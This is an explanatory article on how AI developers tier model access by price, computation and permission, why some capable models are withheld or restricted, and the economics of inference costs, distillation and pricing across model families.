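# Why AI developers sell models in tiers and withhold some of the most capable ones

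## How AI models are sold and what it means to withhold one

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build large AI models and sell access to them. Each offers a model family, a set of models that differ in capability and price. Any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use most of these models. But in 2026, some developers began to reserve their most capable systems, or the least restricted versions of them, for users that they or a government had approved. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of organisations because it is good at finding flaws in software.

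A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that applies them to an input. Training gradually adjusts the parameters until the model predicts well how a text continues, and further training shapes it to answer questions, write code or operate other software. The finished parameters are stored in a file. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough computing power can run the model, but people without a copy can use it only through someone who has one.

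Models read and write text as tokens, units that are often shorter than a word. There are two main ways to pay for a model. A subscriber pays a monthly fee to use an application such as ChatGPT up to a limit. Businesses and programmers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers. Developers charge for API use by the number of tokens, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page and those of its competitors show. Willison (2026) records an example in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, a programmer's running log of model prices. He asked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The request used 40 tokens and the response 20,305, and the bill came to about 20 cents.

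However the customer pays, the model's parameters stay on machines that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and the customer receives only the model's answers. The developer can therefore turn away a customer, block a single request or end the service at short notice. Most of what people now call withholding a model depends on this control.

### Three things called a tier

Developers and journalists use the word "tier" for differences in price, computation and permission. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, illustrates all three.

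A price tier is a model's place in a family of models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for a customer's hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. They are separate models, and Astra costs four times as much per token. Companies differ in what a higher price buys. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, the classes of Claude differ mainly in how hard a problem they can reliably handle, and none specialises in finance or science. OpenAI's models are less strictly ranked by ability. Willison quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who thought the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra was probably better than Astra at technical communication and somewhat worse at most other things.

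Customers can choose how much computation a single model uses. Before it answers, a current model usually generates tokens in which it works through the problem, and the customer pays for those too. OpenAI calls the setting that controls the amount of this work "reasoning effort", and its *Using GPT-6* lists five levels for GPT-6.1 Sol, from low to max. When Willison gave his pelican request to GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost about 12 cents at high effort, 18 cents at the next level and 89 cents at max, all at the same price per token. Customers can also buy speed. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, mentions an "Ultrafast" option for both models. Subscription plans that differ only in their usage limits likewise offer more use of the same model at a higher price.

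An access tier is a level of permission that depends on who the user is and what the work is. Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules meant to prevent misuse of a model. OpenAI loosens some of them for security teams through a programme called Daybreak, which has two levels, Blue and Red. Customers with Blue approval get GPT-6.2 Astra with the same standard safeguards as ordinary customers. Only an organisation with Red approval can have the model refuse fewer security requests, and it must switch the permission on for each request. Individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI warns that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access.

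Anthropic makes the same separation by giving one model two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model at the same price per token. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that want Mythos have to apply, so they can't get access just by spending more or sending fewer requests, as they could with a price tier.

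### From internal use to downloadable weights

Some AI models are never released outside the company that built them. Rojas reports that OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan when internal testing showed that the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. Whether or not outsiders can use a model, the company can use it to work on its own code and research, which is called internal deployment.

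In a restricted release, the developer or a government approves each user. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for "a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers" through Project Glasswing, a programme in which it worked with the US government. By November, organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to its successor through two verification programmes. A restricted release can also be a short stage before general release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced both a limited preview of three models, starting on 26 June, and a plan to make them generally available.

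In a general release, any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use the model. Google presented Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and opened it to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Commercial limits often remain after a general release. Meta, for example, offers its Muse Wonder Full model only to subscribers of its Muse Code service (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*), a condition of sale that customers meet by paying.

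At the open end of the range, the developer publishes the model's weights, making it an open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API in October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November. Some companies offer both open and closed models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists Gemma, a line of open models, beside the Gemini models that Google keeps on its own servers.

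Releasing a model for download, unlike every earlier step, cannot be undone. While a developer hosts a model, it can monitor use, limit the rate of use, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, and shut the model down (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). It can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and whoever has the copy can remove the safeguards cheaply. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. A developer that is unsure about a model therefore has a reason to start with few users, since it can widen access later but cannot withdraw a published model.

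"Withholding a model" can mean different things. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from everyone outside the company. Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.2 from most customers, but they can use the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with certain kinds of work blocked. People who favour open weights would also say that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold all their leading models, because neither company publishes their weights.

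### Vulnerabilities, exploits and dual use

Much of the argument about restricted release concerns software security, and an invented flaw can explain its terms. Suppose a town library puts its readers' accounts online. After a reader logs in, the address of their account page ends in their library card number, say 4071. The site checks that the visitor has logged in, but the programmer forgot to make it check that the card belongs to that visitor. A reader who has logged in can therefore change 4071 to 4072 in the address bar and see another reader's name, home address and loans.

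The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw. Here it might be about ten lines that log in once, step through every card number and save each page. The flaw is called a zero-day as long as the people who maintain the library's software do not know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. Once they learn of it, they can write a correction, or patch, but every other library that runs the same software stays exposed until it installs the patch.

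Important real-world vulnerabilities tend to lie deeper, in the code of browsers, operating systems and network equipment, and finding them has long taken scarce skill and a lot of time. A model that finds them quickly is valuable to both defenders and attackers, so this capability is called dual use. The library's security tester needs the ten-line program to prove that the flaw is real and later to confirm that the patch works, while a thief needs the same program to exploit the flaw.

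Dual use makes safeguards hard to design because the tester and the thief may send the model an identical request. Refusing both leaves the flaw in place for longer, while helping both gives the thief a tool. Only the tester has the library's permission, which the text of the request cannot establish. Similarly, OpenAI's rules for Daybreak count a dual-use activity as abuse when someone carries it out with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. This explains the interest in access tiers, which base part of the decision on who sends the request.

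### Staged release and structured access

The practice of withholding language models predates these security worries. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version less than a tenth that size. The company feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. In what it called a staged release, it published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while selected universities studied the risks. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity and complained that outsiders could not test claims about a model they could not run. In August two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own re-creation of the full model, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in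 computing.

When OpenAI released the last version of GPT-2, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This is weak evidence for either side of the debate over the delay. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2, whose text tended to lose coherence within a page, may never have been good enough to do the feared harm. We can't know what would have happened without the delay. The re-creation of GPT-2 is more informative because it shows that withholding a model gives people time only until someone else builds an equivalent. In this case, two people did so in six months.

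OpenAI went further with its next model, GPT-3, which it sold through an API in 2020 without releasing the weights. In 2022 Toby Shevlane, a researcher on AI governance, named this approach "structured access". The developer provides a capability through an interface it controls, so that it can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. A year later Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, argued that the choice between "open" and "closed" was too crude. She described a gradient of release that runs from fully closed through staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights to fully open. Each step toward openness leaves the developer with less control.

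Toh and Jain point out that both schemes describe what a developer ships and through which interface, and they treat who may have a given capability as a separate question. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 support this distinction. Anthropic hosts both models and keeps their weights, so they are at much the same point on Solaiman's gradient and differ almost entirely in who may use them.

### The current families

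The table lists the main model families as of early December 2026. The roles come from the developers' own descriptions, which are also advertisements. Anthropic's are from its *Models overview*, and those for OpenAI's smaller models are from its *Models*. Google's are from *Gemini 4 Carbon*, *Gemini 4 Argon* and *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (all Kavukcuoglu, 2026). *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes Meta's two larger models, and Willison quotes the company on the smallest. In these descriptions, an "agent" is a model that carries out a task of many steps by using other software.

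| Developer | Model | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Same underlying model as Fable 5.2, for approved work in cybersecurity and biomedical research |
| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Demanding reasoning and long agent tasks |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | Long coding tasks and knowledge work |
| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Balance of speed and intelligence |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Quick, high-volume tasks such as sorting and extracting text |
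| OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Security work, for separately approved organisations |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Hardest projects |
| | GPT-6.2 Sol | Everyday work |
| | GPT-6.1 Terra | Images, operating a computer, clear writing |
| | GPT-6 Luna | Focused, high-volume tasks |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | Strongest model, for long tasks and cybersecurity |
| | Gemini 4 Argon | Coding, office knowledge work and cyber defence, with faster responses than Carbon |
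| | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Fast everyday and agent work |
| | Gemma | Open models |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | Personal and professional agents, for Muse Code subscribers |
| | Muse Wonder | Personal and professional agents |
| | Muse Ember | Small model for steps that agents repeat all day |

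## Why more capable models cost more to run

More capable models tend to be larger. A larger model needs more arithmetic for each token, and the chips that run it have to move more data. Unlike the cost of training, the developer pays this running cost with every request. The cost per request depends on the model's size and on how many customers share the same chips.

### A request in the data centre

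Suppose a customer pastes a contract into a chat window and asks for a summary. Software in a data centre splits the contract into, say, 4,000 tokens and passes them to a group of chips that already hold the model's parameters in memory. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once.

The chips first process the contract, a stage called prefill. Because the whole text is already available, they can work on many tokens in parallel. They also store intermediate results for each token, known as the key-value cache, so that they don't have to process the contract again for every word of the summary. In the next stage, decode, the model produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A summary of 300 tokens therefore takes about 300 passes through the model, and the chips fetch the parameters from memory again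 in each pass.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that prefill typically keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but decode often leaves them idle as data arrives from memory. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) estimated that chips running Llama 3 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter open-weight model, did useful arithmetic at about 17% of their capacity during decode, and he expected 50% or more during prefill. On those figures, an input token costs about a third as much as an output token, which helps explain why developers charge less for input.

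Customers often send the same text again, for example when they ask a second question about a contract. If the operator has kept the cache, the chips can skip most of the prefill. Anthropic cut its charge for such reuse by 75% in September 2026 but did not change the base price of its Fable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### The arithmetic of one token

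A model applies a parameter by multiplying a value by it and adding the result to a running total. Processing a token therefore takes about two operations per active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. In a dense model, the simplest kind, every parameter is active for every token.

A dense model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second can therefore process 2,000 tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens cost about $0.28. A model with 10 billion parameters needs a tenth of the arithmetic, so a million tokens cost about $0.028.

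These assumptions are roughly in line with the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It is rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and Erdil thinks operators can sustain at most 70% of that. He also assumes a rent of $2 an hour, which now looks low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for actual deals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. At those rents, the large model would cost $0.38 or $0.49 per million tokens, and the small one would still cost a tenth as much.

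### Sharing chips among users

The calculation so far assumes that the chip is always busy with arithmetic, which isn't true when it serves a single user. If each parameter takes up one byte, the large model fills 100 GB, and the chip has to read all of it to produce one token. At 4 terabytes (TB) a second, that takes a fortieth of a second. The user gets 40 tokens a second from a chip that could have calculated 2,000, and the cost rises to about $14 per million tokens.

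The same division, memory speed over model size, gives an upper limit on how fast any model can generate tokens when it serves one user. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit at a few tens of tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, even with the fastest memory of the type that GPUs use.

Operators get around this by batching. The chip fetches a block of parameters once and applies it to the next token of many users before fetching another. Each extra user adds almost nothing to the reading time, so the operator can add users with little slowdown until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Erdil gives the number of users at that point as pC/(2B), where p is the number of bytes per parameter, C the operations per second and B the bytes read per second. The figures above give 50 users.

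| Users sharing the chip | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | $13.89 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | $1.39 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | $0.28 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | $0.28 |

Beyond 50 simultaneous users, additional users slow each other down without making tokens cheaper. The formula does not include the model's size, so a small model needs just as many simultaneous users as a large one to reach its lowest cost per token. A restricted release can therefore make each token more expensive if the approved users don't send enough work to fill the chips.

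Real chips do not scale this neatly. *Exstill* (2026) reports how long one user waits for each token on a B300, a newer Nvidia chip, with seven open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The wait was about 1.1 milliseconds regardless of model size, plus about 0.17 milliseconds for every gigabyte of parameters. The largest model had about 16 times as many parameters as the smallest, but by this formula its tokens took only about three times as long. Serving more users at once also lengthened the wait. A second fit in *Exstill* puts it at 1.8 milliseconds plus 0.28 milliseconds for each user. By that formula, ten users would each wait a little over twice as long as one, and the cost per token would fall by a factor of four or five, rather than the factor of ten in the table.

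### What the example leaves out

The example puts 100 GB of parameters on one chip, but an H100 has only 80 GB of memory. Operators split large models across several chips, which must then exchange results many times for each token. For short texts, Erdil finds that the delay in this exchange limits speed more than memory does, and that doubling memory speed shortens the wait for a token by 20% or less. He cites the company Groq, whose chips read up to 80 TB a second from memory, compared with 3.3 TB for the H100. Yet Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest one on Nvidia chips.

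With long texts, memory speed again becomes the main limit, because each user's cache grows with the length of the text. Erdil calculates that chips running Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, read 36 GB of cache to produce each new token when the text is 100,000 tokens long. At $2 an hour per chip, this reading alone costs about $6 per million output tokens. Batching doesn't reduce that cost, since each user has a separate cache. Some newer designs compress the cache. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, stores about a sixth as much per token as Mistral Large 2.

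Idle time also raises costs, because a chip that sits idle at night costs as much to rent as a busy one. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) surveyed more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90% used only the model's name and the number of tokens as inputs. Like the example, these calculators don't account for how many people use the system at once. Prices also have to cover expenses other than chips, including training, staff, safeguards and free use of the product.

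Operators can lower the cost of running a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. The parameters then take up less memory and can be read faster, but the model may become less accurate. Erdil estimates that going from 16 bits to 8 lowers the cost of running Llama 3 70B from $0.70 to $0.37 per million tokens, and that going to 4 bits lowers it to $0.23.

Even so, the simple rule gives costs fairly close to those from Erdil's full model, which includes communication between chips and several ways of saving time. The rule gives $0.19 per million tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model and $1.13 for one with 405 billion. The full model gives $0.27 for Llama 3 70B and $1.31 for Llama 3.1 405B at the speeds Erdil expects customers to prefer.

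Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for the leading closed models. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of parameters and the architecture among the things Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Developers also disclose little about their batch sizes, their idle time and what they pay for chips. Fable 5.2's output sells for about 140 times the $0.28 in the example, but the difference can't be treated as profit, because the model may be much larger than the one in the example, its users send long texts, and the price helps to pay for training.

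### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. Much of each layer consists of separate blocks of parameters called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. The amount of arithmetic depends only on the active parameters, which are the ones used for that token. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, needs about as much arithmetic per token as the dense model in the example.

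A mixture-of-experts model needs far more memory, though. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters fill 13 H100s, before counting any user's cache. Batching also reduces the saving in reading time, because different tokens go to different experts. If the model uses one expert in s for each token and picks them at random, a batch of b tokens uses, on average, a share of 1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ of them. With one expert in 16, a single user's token uses about 6% of the experts, but tokens from 50 users together use about 96%. The chips then read nearly the whole model at every step, so the operator needs many users to spread the cost of running them.

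DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it needs about an eleventh of the arithmetic of Llama 3.1 405B. But Erdil estimates its cost at $1.10 per million tokens, only 16% lower than Llama's, although each user gets tokens almost twice as fast.

### Longer answers and faster service

A model that works through a problem before answering produces more tokens, and later tokens cost more to produce. *SnowballCost* (2026) divides the work of decoding into reading the parameters, which a batch shares, and reading each answer's own cache, which it can't share. The cache grows with every token, so total cache reading rises with the square of the answer's length, and an answer twice as long needs four times as much. In one test, a batch of four answers of 65,000 tokens and twelve of 2,000 took 473 seconds. A formula that used the batch's average length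 predicted 408 seconds, and one that counted each answer separately predicted 459.

Customers usually pay the same price for every token in an answer, so very long answers may earn the developer less than their length suggests. Settings that limit reasoning help both customers and developers. When Anthropic added one to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, business customers were worried about their AI bills, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026).

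For the customer, the cost per token matters less than the cost of a correct result. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) measures the expected cost per correct solution. If an attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds a quarter of the time, a correct solution costs 8 cents on average, so a model that costs 6 cents per attempt and always succeeds is cheaper. The study found that small models gave the best value on basic tasks and reasoning models on complex ones. Common techniques that use extra computation on each answer usually raised the cost of a correct answer.

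Anthropic charges half price for batch processing, in which customers submit a set of requests and collect the answers later. Because these customers can wait, their requests can run on chips that would otherwise be idle, and each answer can be generated slowly. The discount is consistent with the lower cost per request of processing many requests together, but Anthropic has not published how much it saves.

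Running a model faster costs more because it leaves the chips with less paid work. An operator can speed up a model by putting fewer users in each batch, or by spreading the parameters over more chips so that each has less to read. Anthropic's *Fast mode* says the company's service runs the same model in "a faster inference configuration", with up to 2.5 times the output speed, but gives no further technical detail. The premium has fallen quickly. Willison's *Claude* (2026) noted in February that the first version, for Claude Opus 4.6, cost six times the normal price. For Fable 5.2, it costs twice the normal price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

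Better methods may account for some of that fall. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Erdil estimates that this speeds up Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second and raises the cost per token by only 12%.

### Distillation

A developer can also use a large model to build one that is cheaper to run. In distillation, a small model, the student, learns from the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary training pushes a model towards the one token that came next in a text. The teacher gives the student more information by assigning a probability to every possible next token. After "The contract ends in", it might assign 40% to "March", 25% to "June" and almost nothing to "bananas", and the student learns to match these probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the method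 in 2015. Developers can also have the teacher write out solutions to many problems, then train the student on only the correct ones.

The student model still has few parameters, so it stays cheap to run. It usually performs better than it would have without a teacher, but it rarely matches the teacher on the hardest tasks.

This can make a large model worth building even if few customers would pay to use it. As an invented example, suppose a developer spends $100 million on a teacher that it never sells, and the better student earns an extra 50 cents of profit per million tokens. The developer recovers that cost after selling 200 trillion tokens. Ten million customers who each use 100,000 tokens a day would use that many in 200 days. With fewer customers at the same usage, recovering the cost would take longer.

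In April 2025, for example, Meta described Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters, as the teacher of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion. Meta released Maverick for download while Behemoth was still in training. Much less is known about closed model families. Anthropic did not disclose its training methods for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and outsiders can't tell whether its cheaper models were distilled from them. Competitors can also distil a model by collecting its answers, which is why Fable's safeguards also check for attempts to do this.

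### Scarce capacity and Fable 5

A developer may not have enough chips to meet demand, even when customers would pay more than a token costs to produce. Data centres take a long time to build, and training new models uses chips that could otherwise serve customers. A developer that runs short of chips has to limit use, even of a model it considers safe to sell.

Anthropic planned for a shortage of capacity when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, because it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". Customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day. Subscribers to paid plans would get the model at no extra charge through 22 June. After that, the company would remove it from their plans and charge them for each use until it had enough capacity to restore it. Both groups were to use the same model with the same safeguards, so the form of payment can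 explain the difference but the danger of misuse can't. Customers who pay by the token have a reason to limit their use, while subscribers on a flat fee can send more requests at no extra charge.

This arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on 1 July. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limits on it for the first week, an offer Anthropic then extended until 19 July. From 20 July it made Fable 5 a lasting part of its Max and Team Premium plans, again for up to half of the limits. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro and Team Standard plans had to buy credits to use it, and got $100 worth to start with.

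Sood (2026) reported in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* that Anthropic attributed the phased launch to unexpectedly high demand. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, agreed that capacity worries explained the original plan but thought competition had made it untenable. OpenAI included GPT-5.6 Sol in an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, and he asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers* also called the extension to 19 July a likely response to OpenAI's pricing.

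Competition can't have created new chips, so Anthropic either found room for its subscribers within a few weeks or had more room in June than it had thought. Willison wondered whether it would have to cut back on training to free some GPUs. The company's announcements contain no figures for demand or spare capacity, so it's unclear which happened. The deadlines probably made the shortage worse, since Willison said many people were losing sleep to get the most out of Fable 5 before it went away.

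Anthropic still limits access to the model by plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Fable uses up a subscriber's weekly limit faster than other Claude models do, and Pro subscribers normally have to buy credits for it. When Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, Anthropic gave Pro subscribers the Fable models for one week, for up to half of their usual limits, according to its German help page *Claude Fable 5.2 Startangebote*.

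## How prices are set across a model family

A developer loses money on every request if it charges less than the model costs to run. It can charge much more than that if customers will pay and rivals don't undercut it. Its own smaller models also limit what it can charge for the largest one, because customers who find that too expensive can buy a cheaper one instead.

### Prices in December 2026

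The table groups models by their standard API price in early December 2026, in US dollars per million tokens. Anthropic gives the price of Fable 5.2 on its product page, and CloudPrice, an independent price tracker, lists prices for the other Claude models. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the prices of GPT-6 Cyber, Astra and Sol, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gives those of the Gemini models. Willison recorded the remaining prices when those models came out.

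| Input | Output | Models |
|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $100.00 | GPT-6 Cyber (approved organisations only) |
| $8.00 | $40.00 | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 (approved organisations only), GPT-6.2 Astra |
| $4.00 | $20.00 | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon |
| $3.00 | $15.00 | Gemini 4 Neon |
| $2.00 | $10.00 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| $1.50 | $7.50 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
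| $1.00 | $5.00 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| $0.10 | $0.50 | Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Muse Ember |

Google doubled the prices of its two strongest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, on 1 December, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*. Google had announced in advance that the launch price was introductory. Its cheap model, Hydrogen, cost only 25% less than those two before the increase and now costs 62.5% less.

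The companies seem to set prices by looking at each other's lists. Many of their prices match to the cent, although their costs are unlikely to, because they use different chips and build their models differently. Output also costs exactly five times as much as input for every model in the table. Anthropic cut its top price from $10 for input and $50 for output to $8 and $40 on 9 November, and OpenAI made the same cut eight days later. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna in September at $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic's small model at the time, Haiku 4.5, cost ten times as much, according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). Its successor, Haiku 5.5, launched at the same price as Luna, and Meta's Muse Ember matched both in November.

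The three cheapest models differ more in price on long prompts. Haiku costs five times its normal price above 100,000 tokens. Ember's price triples above 200,000 tokens. Luna's input price doubles above 272,000 tokens, and its output price rises by half.

### Price discrimination by quality

Price discrimination means earning different margins from different customers on much the same product. A seller who knew the most each customer would pay could charge exactly that. An AI developer doesn't know this, and any customer can choose any model on its public list. It therefore has to design the list so that customers who are willing to pay more choose to do so.

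*Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978), by Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen, models a single seller whose buyers differ in how much they value quality. The seller offers the keenest buyers the quality that suits them best. It offers the others lower quality than they would choose if products were priced at cost, because the keenest buyers might otherwise switch to a cheaper product.

Suppose a developer sells a large model and a small one, and two buyers, a bank and a student, each need one month's use of a model. The bank values the large model at $10 and the small one at $4. The student values the large model at $3 and the small one at $2.50. A month's use costs the developer $2 for the large model and $0.20 for the small one. Each buyer picks the model whose value to them exceeds its price by the most, and in a tie picks the one the developer would rather sell.

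If the developer sells only the large model, it should charge $10. Only A buys at that price, and the profit is $8. A price of $3 would attract both buyers but earn a profit of only $2.

If the developer also sells the small model at $2.50, B buys it and the developer earns a further $2.30. But A could now switch to the small model and come out $1.50 ahead. To keep A on the large model, the developer has to make it an equally good deal, so it cuts the large model's price to $8.50. It now earns $6.50 from A and $2.30 from B, or $8.80 in total.

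Now suppose the developer makes the small model worse in a way that only A minds, perhaps by limiting the length of the documents it accepts. A now values the small model at $3, while B still values it at $2.50. A would gain only 50 cents by switching, so the large model can cost $9.50.

| What the developer offers | Price of large model | Price of small model | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | $10.00 | – | $8.00 |
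| Both models | $8.50 | $2.50 | $8.80 |
| Both, with the small model made worse | $9.50 | $2.50 | $9.80 |
| Both, against a rival's small model at $0.50 | $6.50 | $0.50 | $4.80 |

Making the small model worse earns the developer an extra dollar, which A pays. This works only because B doesn't mind the change. If B also valued the small model less, the developer would have to cut its price, and then cut the large model's price by the same amount to stop A from switching. With one buyer of each kind, making the small model worse therefore raises profit only if A's value for it falls by more than twice as much as B's. With ten buyers like B for every A, A's value would have to fall by more than eleven times as much. A developer with many customers for its cheap model therefore has little to gain from changes those customers would notice.

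The mix of customers also determines whether the small model is worth selling. Before any spoiling, offering it costs the developer $1.50 for each buyer like A and earns $2.30 for each buyer like B, so the developer does better without it if there are fewer than about 65 B's for every 100 A's. The theory can therefore explain why a company might hold back a cheap model, but not why it would refuse to sell its strongest model to customers willing to pay the full price. A company that does so needs some other reason, such as a shortage of chips, a fear that competitors will distil the model, or a risk of misuse.

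### What a rival's small model changes

The last row of the table adds a rival whose small model is as good as the developer's unspoiled one and costs 50 cents. A could gain $3.50 by buying from the rival, so the developer can charge no more than $6.50 for its large model. It also has to match the rival's 50-cent price for the small model to keep B. Spoiling its small model no longer helps, because A would buy the rival's instead, and B would leave too if it noticed the change.

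Rival hosts can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, subject to its licence, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) described a surge in the use of open models in July and a shift in competition from benchmark scores to price. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, came out in October at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gave it 55 points on an index that combines several benchmarks, against 58 for Opus 5.5 and 53 for Claude Fable 5.1, which then cost five times as much per token as Kimi. Some customers may have had good reasons to pay that much for Fable 5.1, since a single index leaves out many kinds of work, but a developer can't count on everyone to do so.

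### Versions of the same product

Some manufacturers have deliberately damaged a product to sell it as a lower-priced version. *Damaged Goods* (1996), by Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee, describes Intel's 486SX, a cheaper version of the 486 processor with its built-in unit for fast arithmetic disabled. IBM sold a slower version of one of its laser printers, with an extra chip that made it pause. The lower-priced version can cost more to make than the undamaged one, because damaging it takes an extra step.

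Deneckere and McAfee also showed that selling a damaged version alongside the good one can leave the seller and every buyer better off than selling only the good one. In the invented example, A gains nothing when only the large model is on sale, at $10. When the spoiled small model is also on sale, A pays $9.50 and gains 50 cents. A's only complaint is that an unspoiled small model would have lowered the price further.

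Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian's *Versioning* (1998) turned the idea into business advice for sellers of information goods such as software and databases, which cost a lot to create and almost nothing to copy. They recommended making the best version first and then removing features that only some customers would pay for, such as speed, resolution or up-to-date data.

AI developers sell speed in much the same way. A million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 at the standard rate, $20 in batch processing, $24 for eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours, and $28 for those that can wait up to two. Fast mode costs $80 and Ultrafast $120. Faster service costs more to provide, so price discrimination can't explain the whole difference. But the price of Ultrafast will double to $240 on 1 March 2027, and an increase set months ahead looks more like the end of an introductory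 offer than a forecast of costs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud also each add 10% to the price of certain models when a customer needs the processing to stay in a particular region.

Small AI models differ from the 486SX in that they cost less to run than large ones. In the example, serving B with the small model creates $2.30 of value beyond its cost, while the large one would create only $1, so even a developer that knew exactly what every customer would pay would sell B the small model. Selling cheaper models is therefore not evidence that a developer deliberately made them worse.

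### Is there evidence of deliberate degradation?

No public evidence shows an AI developer making a small model worse to protect the price of a larger one. Proof would probably have to come from internal documents, since outsiders can't tell whether the company could have sold a better small model at the same price.

Anthropic seems not to have held back Claude Opus 5 to protect the price of Fable 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 was better than Fable 5 at many tasks and cost half as much per token. eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* cites Anthropic's own result on one coding test, CursorBench, where Opus 5 almost matched Fable 5's best score at half the cost per task. A company intent on protecting Fable's price would have released a weaker Opus, or none. Anthropic may still have held back improvements to other models in the family, and nobody outside the company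 would know.

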